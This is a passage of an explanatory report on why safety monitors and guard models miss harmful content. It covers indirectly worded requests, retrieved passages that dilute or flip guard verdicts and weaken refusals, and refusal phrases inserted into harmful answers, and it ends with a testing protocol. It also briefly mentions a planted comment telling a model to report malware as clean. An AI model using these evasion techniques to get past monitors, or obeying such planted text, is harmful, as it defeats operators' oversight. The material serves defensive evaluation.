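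Talos recommends keeping a less restricted model in reserve, which could shorten these delays. Another Cisco Talos newsletter, *The story behind the intelligence*, proposes a system that reroutes refused requests to such a model. GLM-5.3's success with the fingerprinting script suggests that this can work, but a model that never refuses could still follow a comment telling it to report the malware as clean.

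## Harmful requests that pass because they are worded indirectly

A harmful request can get past a classifier by leaving out the forbidden words that make a scanner stop at decoys. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed the harmful prompts that their guard model had passed. Some only implied the harm, and others presented a request for misinformation as an ordinary writing task. In the prompt logs examined in Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, criminals also claimed legitimate purposes for their requests.

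To test whether indirect wording causes a classifier to miss harmful requests, a researcher has to reword the same request. Comparing missed requests with caught ones isn't enough, because they may also differ in topic or seriousness. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, reworded 647 harmful requests and tested them on seven monitors, which are classifiers that check requests to another model.

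### One request in three wordings

The requests come from three public test sets, and each request has a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version names the action in neutral words, and the indirect version leaves the aim implied. One version is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the 647 originals were already indirect, so a guard's score on the original test sets is a very weak measure of how it handles indirect wording.

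Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness. Two people then checked a sample of 100 sets. They judged that the intent was unchanged in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore fairly reliable, unlike comparisons between direct and blunt.

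Some indirect versions also add a hypothetical or another stated setting, so the experiment partly tests topical framing as well as explicitness. The indirect versions are also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones. Length alone can't explain the results, because the monitors flagged the blunt versions more often than the shorter direct ones.

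Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67. The rewriting model had refused to rewrite 29 of those, mostly about biology, so the results provide little evidence about biological weapons, where companies tend to be strictest.

The target model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. A model that complies in 10% of its replies to each request would therefore count as answering 57% of requests (1 − 0.9⁸). This standard is strict but reasonable, since an attacker can ask more than once.

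Four of the monitors were text guards: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three used Gemma's activations. Two were trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used that threshold for all three wordings.

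### What Gemma answered and the monitors missed

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 of the requests all eight times they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer wording. The last column of the table shows how many of these 344 each monitor passed in a wording that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | Blunt versions flagged | Indirect versions flagged | Indirect, refused by Gemma: flagged | Indirect, answered by Gemma: flagged | Missed, out of 344 |
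|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Softer wording led Gemma to answer more often and every monitor to flag less often. Even the best text guard missed about 44% of the 344 requests, and the worst missed more than 90%.

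The two middle columns matter because a monitor adds little protection when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway, although the flag may still alert the operator to a suspicious user. An ordinary benchmark would report only that the linear probe flagged 43% of all indirect requests, but the probe flagged the ones Gemma answered at about half that rate.

The guards flagged a larger share of the indirect requests Gemma refused than of those it answered, and the mix of topics is unlikely to explain this gap. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four text guards together flagged refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones. Requests within a category can still vary in seriousness, so Gemma may have answered the milder ones. The comparison between wordings doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same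 647 requests throughout.

gpt-oss-safeguard has the smallest gap and the fewest misses, but its verdicts were unstable. Its scores bunch so tightly near the maximum that tiny numerical differences settled some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict when Karne repeated the run, so the figures in the table are majority votes over three runs.

Karne repeated the work on text guards with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 27 requests when they were blunt and 482 when they were indirect. Of the 470 it answered only when they were indirect, the guards missed between 195 and 422. Both models are open, and Karne ran them without a system prompt and with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Every request was a single message in English. A commercial chatbot that reasons about a request before answering might do better, and a harmful request spread over several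 messages might be harder to catch. The monitors judged only the request, so the study doesn't show whether an output guard would have caught the answers.

### Are the indirect requests simply milder?

If an indirect request asks for less than a direct one, Gemma was right to answer it and the monitors were right to let it pass. The checks on intent are evidence against this possibility, but the replies are better evidence because they show what the user would have received.

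Karne had two automated graders compare each answer with the original request instead of the softened version. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests. One judged that all 198 answers they rated gave the user what the original asked for in usable form, and the other judged that 194 of 200 did. If anything, the automated graders seem to have undercounted harmful answers. Some of the remaining 47 requests may really have become milder, but they are too few to account for the misses of any monitor in the table.

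For Qwen3-32B, Karne also found that even the best guard missed 195 requests, 186 of which got an answer that automated grading rated harmful.

The grades don't show that the person asking means harm. A novelist could send some of the indirect versions word for word. But the reply would contain the same usable help, so a policy that forbids providing it would still require a block. This objection is stronger where the policy depends on who is asking, as it does for much of biology and computer security.

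### Why AUROC stayed high

Most of these monitors would look good in an ordinary evaluation. Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item h scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item b:

AUROC = P( s(h) > s(b) ).

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every monitor scored at least 0.94 on the direct and blunt versions. On the indirect versions, six of the seven scored between 0.83 and 0.96, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.70.

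AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. Suppose every harmful request scores higher than exactly 95% of harmless ones. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that flags only the top 1% of harmless requests lies above every harmful score, so the monitor catches no harmful requests. Softer wording had a similar but less extreme effect. It lowered many harmful requests' scores below the threshold, though they still ranked above most everyday chat. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but flagged 54% of them.

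AUROC also pools requests the model answers with those it refuses, so high scores on the refused requests can hide low scores on the answered ones, which are the ones that matter.

Other work also shows a gap between detectors' overall performance and how much they catch at low false-positive rates. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two ways of detecting harmful prompts from activations differed by only 0.007 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate one caught 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a detector reason can raise its overall accuracy but reduce how much it catches at very low false-positive rates.

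An operator could lower the threshold to catch more harmful requests. When Karne allowed each monitor to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39, though Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. That setting would also cause ten times as many wrongful blocks, and every monitor still caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

The miss counts in the table also depend on which harmless prompts set the threshold. Karne's thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Resetting them to flag 1% of that collection raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. The shift can be larger when the first set of prompts is artificial. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set one activation-based detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions.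 It then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Still, the gap between refused and answered requests appeared with both of Karne's collections.

### Making a request look blunt without changing its text

The flag rates show that verdicts change with the wording, but rewriting a sentence changes many things at once, so the rates can't show what inside a guard responds to the wording. Karne therefore kept the text the same and changed Qwen3Guard's activations.

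Karne first took half of the requests and computed the average difference d between the guard's activations for the blunt version and for the indirect version. The test used the other half, and only indirect requests that Gemma had answered. While the guard processed each one, Karne added a multiple of d to its activations at eight layers:

h′ = h + α · d.

Here h is the original activation and α is the strength of the push. At α = 1, the push moves the activations as far as bluntly rewriting an indirect request does on average. The table shows the share of requests that the guard flagged.

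| Strength of the push (α) | Towards bluntness | Towards bluntness, harm direction removed | Towards bluntness, learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A full push raised the guard's flag rate from 26% to 100%. A random push of the same size had no effect, so disturbing the guard was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

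Karne tested whether the push raised the flag rate only because blunt wording carries information about harm (third and fourth columns). The harm direction is the average difference between the guard's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. When Karne removed that component from the push, the flag rate still rose to 85%. Karne also computed a bluntness direction from 450 harmless requests, each rewritten in the same three ways. Because all of the requests were harmless, this direction can't contain a difference between harmful and harmless content, yet it raised the flag rate to 96%.

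This is the best evidence in the study that the guard uses explicit wording itself as a cue. It fits the suspicion, raised by Golchin and Wetter's analysis of test sets, that training on overtly worded requests teaches a classifier to look for overt wording. Karne calls the result consistent with the other findings, not proof of them. The result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention. Removing a single direction may also leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations, since earlier research found safety behaviour spread over several directions.

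The test also used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the same push would make the guard flag an ordinary question. Knowing that would help to show whether the guard responds to bluntness alone or to bluntness combined with a harmful subject. Karne's training experiments address the question differently, by teaching guards to disregard the difference in wording.

### Activation probes share the gap

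In Karne's results, the probes did worse than most of the text guards on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, even though the large model a probe monitors may have understood a request that a small guard misreads. Both trained probes flagged refused indirect requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones, and Latent Guard 2.8 times as often. Among the text guards, only Llama Guard 3 had a wider gap, at 6.4 times.

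Gemma's activations suggest a reason. Karne measured how far each request lay along Gemma's own harm direction, in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. The threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts was 2.1, between the two averages. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened, the softest version it answered measured an average of 3.8 lower than the blunt version. The softer wording apparently weakened both the refusal and the signal that a probe needs. *False Sense of Security* (2025) had already found that probes for malicious prompts rely mainly on trigger words and patterns of phrasing.

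In a follow-up study, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found a second cause, which depends on where in the prompt a probe takes its reading. They tested 15 open models with prompts that other researchers had reworded or disguised. They compared readings at the end of the user's request with readings at the last token before the reply, where the model may already be set to refuse.

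To tell a judgement about the request from a plan to refuse it, they used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π(A,B) be the probability that, among these prompts, one that A refused gets a higher score from A's probe than one that A answered, and define π(B,A) in the same way for B. Their measure is

Π = π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1.

B answered every prompt in this set that A refused. If both probes produced the same scores, Π would be zero, because any success in predicting A's refusals would be an equal failure in predicting B's. Π is positive if each probe follows its own model's decision. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Π was 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would open with a refusal, which is a direct sign of its decision.

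Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation, explicitness, fits probes that read the end of the request, while probes that read just before the reply mostly copy the model's own decision. At the same rate of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts just before the reply and 23% at the end of the request, while the models' refusals caught 32%. Much of Latent Guard's apparent advantage over the refusals may consist of refusals and half-answers that the researchers missed, because they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. They audited the replies to 135 harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. A probe that copies the decision to refuse also can't be a good independent check on it, because wording that gets the model to answer lowers the probe's score too.

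Karne's data only partly fit this account, which predicts the widest gap for probes that read just before the reply. A linear probe at that position did have a wider gap (3.8) than one at the last word of the request (2.7), but a probe that averaged over the whole request had the widest (5.7). Where a probe reads seems to matter, but it can't fully explain the gap.

### Stacking monitors barely helps

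Operators often run several monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153 harmful requests and the best pair missed 108. But two monitors also make more false alarms than one, and this pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With its threshold lowered to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from flagging more prompts.

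When Karne held each pair to a combined false-positive rate of 1%, none beat the best single monitor. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163 requests, and a stack of all seven monitors missed 184. Averaging the two monitors' rankings of a request, instead of flagging it when either monitor flagged it, helped in only one of the 21 pairs, where it reduced the misses to 133.

Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. But the arithmetic points to a second cause that is at least as important. To stay within a combined 1%, both monitors need stricter thresholds. If each may flag only about 0.5% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard misses 221 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 238. Even if their misses were unrelated, the pair would still miss about

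344 × (221/344) × (238/344) ≈ 153,

which is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard on its own at 1%. Karne's own estimate, from the exact thresholds, is 149. The overlap between the two monitors accounts for only the difference between 149 and the observed 163, so even a pair with completely different weaknesses would have gained almost nothing at this budget unless its members were individually better at catching indirect requests.

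## Harmful content that passes because of the text around it

Karne got harmful requests past guard models by rewording them. A harmful request can also pass without rewording when harmless text beside it changes the guard's verdict. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), this can happen without an attacker, because a guard that checks the whole prompt also checks the retrieved documents.

### Wikipedia passages and guard verdicts

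She and colleagues measured how often this changes a verdict. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used a keyword search to find five English Wikipedia passages for each. Five guards then judged every query with and without its passages. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers prompted to act as guards.

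As input guards, the five models changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. Of these flips, 72% were negative, meaning the guard caught the query alone but missed it with the passages. The gpt-oss models changed their verdicts least often, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdicts by far the most often, at 24%. About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips were negative, so the passages raised its miss rate by roughly 24 × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five guards was 7.3 points, and Llama Guard 4 alone accounts for about half of that.

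To test output guards, the researchers had eight language models answer the queries using the passages, which produced 54,179 answers. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with only the query and once with the query and passages. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% across guards. The model gpt-oss-20b was the second most consistent input guard but the least consistent output guard, so developers can't assume that a guard that does well in one role will do well in the other.

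The answers had no correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the output flips by hand and found that 64% were negative. A negative flip can be a harmful answer that the guard newly passes or a harmless one that it newly blocks, so this result doesn't establish their claim that guards often miss harmful answers they had previously caught. In a sample of 200 that combines these flips with 50 from harmless queries, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe. The 64% therefore includes wrongful blocks as well as wrongful passes, and doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through.

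### How much text, and does it matter what it is about?

A single passage caused most of the flips. Going from one passage to eight only raised gpt-oss-20b's output flip rate from 12.4% to 15.5%, and the other output guards changed less. But in two input guards, extra passages increased the share of flips in which the guard started missing a harmful query rather than catching one. Between one passage and ten, that share rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4, and from 50%, where new misses and corrections cancel out, to 75% for Llama Guard 3.

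Relevant passages usually change a guard's verdict more often than random ones do, but the difference is modest and depends on the model. When She and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with random ones, the input flip rate fell for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but rose for Llama Guard 4 and slightly for Llama Guard 2. The output flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five guards.

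The researchers also tested the passages with 1,569 harmless queries, drawn from test sets and designed to sound dangerous. About 14% of input verdicts flipped, but only 33% of the flips were negative, and most corrected a wrongful block. So the passages tended to push the guards towards "safe" whatever the query was, which She and colleagues call a benign-context bias. The effect resembles raising the threshold for blocking, and an operator who looked only at complaints about wrongful blocks might mistake it for an improvement.

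She and her colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Another possible cause is dilution of the harmful text by the harmless text around it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia prose and tested 15 guards. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts in inputs of about 250 words, but only 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words. When the researchers used copies of the harmful text as filler instead, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68% over the same lengths. Most of the drop therefore came from dilution rather than length.

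Dilution could explain why the first passage had most of the effect in the RAG study, since a one-sentence query is already a small part of the input once a 1,000-character passage is added. Dilution affects some guards more than others. At 32,000 words, gpt-oss-safeguard still caught 69% of harmful texts, while WildGuard caught almost none and often failed to give a readable verdict. Guards caught slightly more harmful texts when the filler was on the same topic, the opposite of what She and colleagues usually found.

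### Two fixes that helped little

When she and her colleagues set the guard model gpt-oss-120b to high reasoning effort, its flip rate fell by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. They left the smaller gpt-oss-20b out of the results because it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

They also told the guards to ignore retrieved documents. This reduced flips in three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but it increased the negative share in four of the five input guards. The lower flip rate is little improvement if the instruction mostly prevented flips that corrected errors.

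Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one deals with dilution more directly. In tests on six guards, Chen, Wu and Hu recovered much of the lost detection this way, but the false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. False positives rise because each additional check can produce a false alarm, and one flagged piece is enough to block the whole text.

### Relevant pages weaken a model's own refusals

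Retrieved text also affects whether the main model refuses. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that models gave unsafe answers far more often with safe documents than with no documents. Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets in the study contained harmful answers, so in most cases the documents can't simply have supplied the harmful information.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested which features of a page have this effect. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page on its relevance to the request and on whether it supported or opposed what the request asked for. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters opened a chosen page before answering. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

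The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with an on-topic page and 1.72 with an off-topic page. The off-topic pages covered malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a Linux security flaw. The page therefore had to match the request to weaken refusals, and a sensitive subject alone was not enough. Pasting the on-topic pages into the prompt, without any browsing, still gave an average of 2.47, so most of the increase came from the text itself.

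Even pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, raised the average to 2.25. The paper calls this a 25% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It averaged about 0.7 points for the four models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and 0.2 for the other four, so the overall increase would probably have been smaller with a more varied set of models.

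To measure the effect on refusals more directly, the researchers used pages that opposed the request and estimated how likely two Qwen models were to begin a reply with a word typical of refusals.

| What the model read before answering | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| On-topic page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| On-topic page with its topic words replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
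| Off-topic page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the topic words brought back most of the refusals even though the warnings stayed on the page, which is good evidence that the topic matters. The size of the drop in refusals is less reliable. The list of refusal openings includes words such as "I" and "As", which can also begin a helpful answer. The researchers selected requests for which the page had already made the answer more harmful, so the drop on a typical request is probably smaller. They report using 50 such requests per model from a pool of 100, but elsewhere count only 26 and 28 in that pool, so it isn't clear exactly how they chose the sample.

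The harmful details seem to come mostly from the model. In the cases the researchers traced, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. Nawal and colleagues suggest that an on-topic page activates knowledge the model already has, even when the page argues against using that knowledge.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. With opposing pages, and leaving out copyright requests, the score rose by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. It rose by 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all older models, so the results are weak evidence about those on sale in late 2026.

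### Comparing the findings on relevance

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of a document's topic from the effect of the information in it. They gave five open models harmful questions with documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random safe documents. Documents with the answer led to the most unsafe replies in every model. Random documents led to the fewest, partly because the models often replied that the documents didn't contain the requested information. Compared with no documents, on-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the unsafe rate only in Qwen 2.5 7B. The rate rose slightly in Phi-4 and was about the same or lower in the other three.

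The Qwen models were also affected most in Nawal and colleagues' results. A relevant page can weaken a model's refusals without supplying the answer, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

Relevance still seems to matter more for refusals than for guard verdicts. In She and colleagues' study, random passages flipped many of the guards' verdicts, whereas off-topic pages barely affected the web agents. The results are compatible because a guard only labels text, while an agent must either answer or refuse. Any harmless prose can dilute the evidence a guard relies on, but a page about gardening would do little to make an agent answer a question about explosives.

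Search tools are designed to return relevant pages, so they tend to supply text that can weaken both defences at once. Nawal and colleagues saw some of this when they tested Llama Guard 3 on the same material. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests alone but 86.1% of them with the page attached. Among pairs where it flagged the request alone and the page looked safe by itself, it flagged only 78.2%.

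Checking the finished answers worked better. An output filter based on Llama Guard 3 reduced the share of agent answers that scored 3 or higher from 46% to 5%. However, its false-positive rate was 21–25% with retrieved pages and 7–9% without them. Safety instructions in the prompt require fewer resources, but *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that they only partly restored refusals in models with retrieval access.

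Retrieved text can also make a model refuse when it shouldn't. Planted documents can cause this error, and *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it occurring when harmful passages are retrieved alongside a harmless question.

### Refusal phrases that make harmful answers look safe

The misleading text can also be part of the answer. Output guards are trained on many refusals, which are normally safe, but an answer can contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful help.

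*When Refusal Looks Safe* found almost no refusals labeled "harmful" in two datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had that label. In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner models, 114 of 19,750 did (0.58%). This is probably because developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse harmful prompts and harmful answers from models without safety training, so refusals and harmful content rarely appear in the same answer.

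The researchers then added short refusal phrases to 282 otherwise unchanged harmful answers and tested nine guard variants from six families. For comparison, they added neutral or unrelated sentences in the same place. The table shows the share of harmful answers for which at least one of three added phrases turned a correct "harmful" verdict into a wrongful pass. The last column shows the results when the refusal test was repeated after the researchers tried to suppress the shortcut.

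| Guard | Refusal phrase | Other sentence | Refusal phrase, after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not tried |
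| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not tried |

WildGuard caught only 67% of these answers before the refusal phrases were added, and it lost more than half of those correct detections afterward. The effect is much less certain for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, where refusal phrases caused failures only about two percentage points more often than other sentences did. Failure rates were often higher on a second test set, reaching 59% for WildGuard, but the paper doesn't compare refusal phrases with other sentences on that set.

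The two Nemotron guards were among the least affected. Their developers used data based on Aegis2, a dataset with 5,200 additional safe answers that include refusals, explanations of harm, and offers of other help. This variety may have made refusal wording a less useful cue. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the data made the difference.

Some guards also report whether an answer is a refusal, and the added phrases often made them get this wrong too. At least one phrase made WildGuard mislabel 52% of the harmful answers as refusals. The study didn't test GLiGuard, but GLiGuard marks detected refusals as safe, so the same mistake would make it wrongly pass a harmful answer.

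*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar weakness in models that judge whether attacks on chatbots have succeeded. Adding a nominal refusal to 300 otherwise unchanged harmful replies flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Random variation can't explain the GPT-4o-mini result, because that model changed its verdict on only 0.5% of replies when it judged the same text repeatedly. The added text also introduced a hypothetical setting, which may account for some of the effect.

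A stricter grading prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's failures from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already warned that a refusal followed by operational detail was unsafe, so the warning alone was not enough. The stricter prompt brought a much larger improvement than She and colleagues got from telling guards to ignore retrieved documents. A few words attached to an answer may be easier for a model to disregard than several paragraphs of related text.

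### What suppressing the refusal shortcut cost

*When Refusal Looks Safe* reduced the shortcut without retraining the guards' weights. It trained a set of on/off switches to find the attention heads and neurons most involved in it, then permanently disabled those parts. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and from 17.0% to 4.0% on a dataset not used to choose the switches.

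The paper concludes that normal performance was broadly preserved, because the average F1 score barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%. F1 combines precision P, the share of "harmful" verdicts that are correct, with recall R, the share of harmful answers that the guard catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. If recall rises while F1 stays almost the same, precision must fall. The change was largest for Llama Guard 3 1B, whose recall rose from 64% to 77% while its F1 fell from 66.8% to 65.3%, so its precision must have fallen from about 70% to 56%. In a test set with 1,406 harmless answers, that means about 168 wrongful blocks instead of 79. This guard may seem resistant to refusal phrases partly because it flags more answers of every kind.

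The other side effects were mostly smaller. The five guards that label refusals recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals on average, down from 98.9%, although WildGuard fell from 98.0% to 93.1%. Only Qwen3Guard 0.6B caught fewer harmful answers on the main test set, by 3.2 percentage points. A version of the method that disabled only neurons eliminated WildGuard's failures when the refusal phrase came first, but it also reduced the share of ordinary harmful answers that WildGuard caught from 67% to 30%.

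## Testing whether a verdict survives a change of frame

An ordinary benchmark presents each item once, in one wording and without context, so it would miss the drop in WildGuard's detections that Karne found when requests became indirect. To find such a weakness, a tester has to present the same item in at least two frames, with nothing else changed, and compare the verdicts.

### Where the method comes from

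Software engineers often don't know the correct output of a complicated program, so they use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs instead. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same answer for x and for 180° − x.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language software with CheckList, a method and tool for writing tests. Its simplest tests are short examples with known answers. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the output and checks that it stays the same, while a directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Both kinds work on unlabelled data. The researchers tested five systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines made them fail in 6% to 21% of cases.

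*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) brought this style of testing to hate speech filters. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain hateful posts and 11 contain harmless posts that closely resemble them, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Perspective, a commercial filter from Google's Jigsaw, caught 98.6% of the plainest statements of hatred but passed only 15.6% of the posts that quoted hatred to condemn it. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, passed 79.8% of those posts but caught only 7.9% of the plainest statements. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages.

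Most HateCheck cases come from templates with a blank for the name of a group, a technique that Dixon and colleagues had used before. The templates allow a counterfactual fairness test, which checks whether a classifier treats a sentence the same way whichever group it mentions. The two academic models in the study treated sentences differently depending on the group, and made more mistakes on content about some groups than others.

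Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to commercial moderation software. They read 2,000 real messages, found 121 toxic ones that the writers had disguised, and derived eleven kinds of change that leave a toxic message toxic. Filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei wrongly passed up to 84%, 51% and 83% of the altered messages. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applied the same method to pictures of text, with 21 kinds of change. Both papers tested only toxic content, so a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly.

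### A protocol

A test for frame invariance can combine these ideas with the precautions that later studies of guard models have taken.

1. **Choose harmful and harmless seed items.** They should cover the topics that the service actually sees. Not every item will work. Karne found that some requests are harmful because of the claim they make, and no rewording can soften them without changing the request.

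2. **Change one thing at a time.** The tester can change the topic words, the stated setting, the explicitness (Karne's three levels are one ready-made scale) or the surrounding text. If a rewrite adds a hospital and also softens the verb, nobody can tell which change caused a flip. Two controls help. One is to submit the unchanged item again, since some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, give different verdicts from run to run. The other is a neutral change of the same length, because extra text can dilute harmful content whatever the text is about.

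3. **Have people confirm that the harm is unchanged.** They should see the versions in random order, without the classifier's verdicts, and judge them against a written policy. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of test cases from leading automatic methods had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators judge every case. When fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template, 173 of 3,901 in all.

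4. **Fix the threshold on ordinary traffic, then leave it alone.** Karne's 1% threshold depended on the 100 highest scores among 10,000 prompts, so a sample of a few hundred would be too small. To compare two classifiers, the tester should first match their false-positive rates, because a classifier that flags more of everything also catches more harm. Mishra and colleagues did this by setting each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless items as the model itself refused. Their test set also includes harmless requests reworded to sound alarming, which many studies of evasion leave out.

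5. **Report flips separately for harmful and harmless items, in both directions.** Combined figures can hide opposite failures. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose models as moderators on seven benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

6. **Add counterfactual pairs.** These show whether the verdict still changes when the intent does.

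### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 400 harmful and 400 harmless items through a classifier, first in neutral form and then in a new setting that doesn't change how harmful they are.

| Items | Flagged in neutral form | Flagged when framed | Flag lost | Flag gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 harmful | 360 | 300 | 70 | 10 |
| 400 harmless | 8 | 40 | 3 | 35 |
| All 800 | 368 | 340 | 73 | 45 |

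Changing the frame changed 118 of the 800 verdicts. The flip rate is 20% (80/400) for harmful items and 9.5% (38/400) for harmless ones. The overall flag rate moved only from 46% to 42.5%, so an operator who watched only that rate would probably not be concerned.

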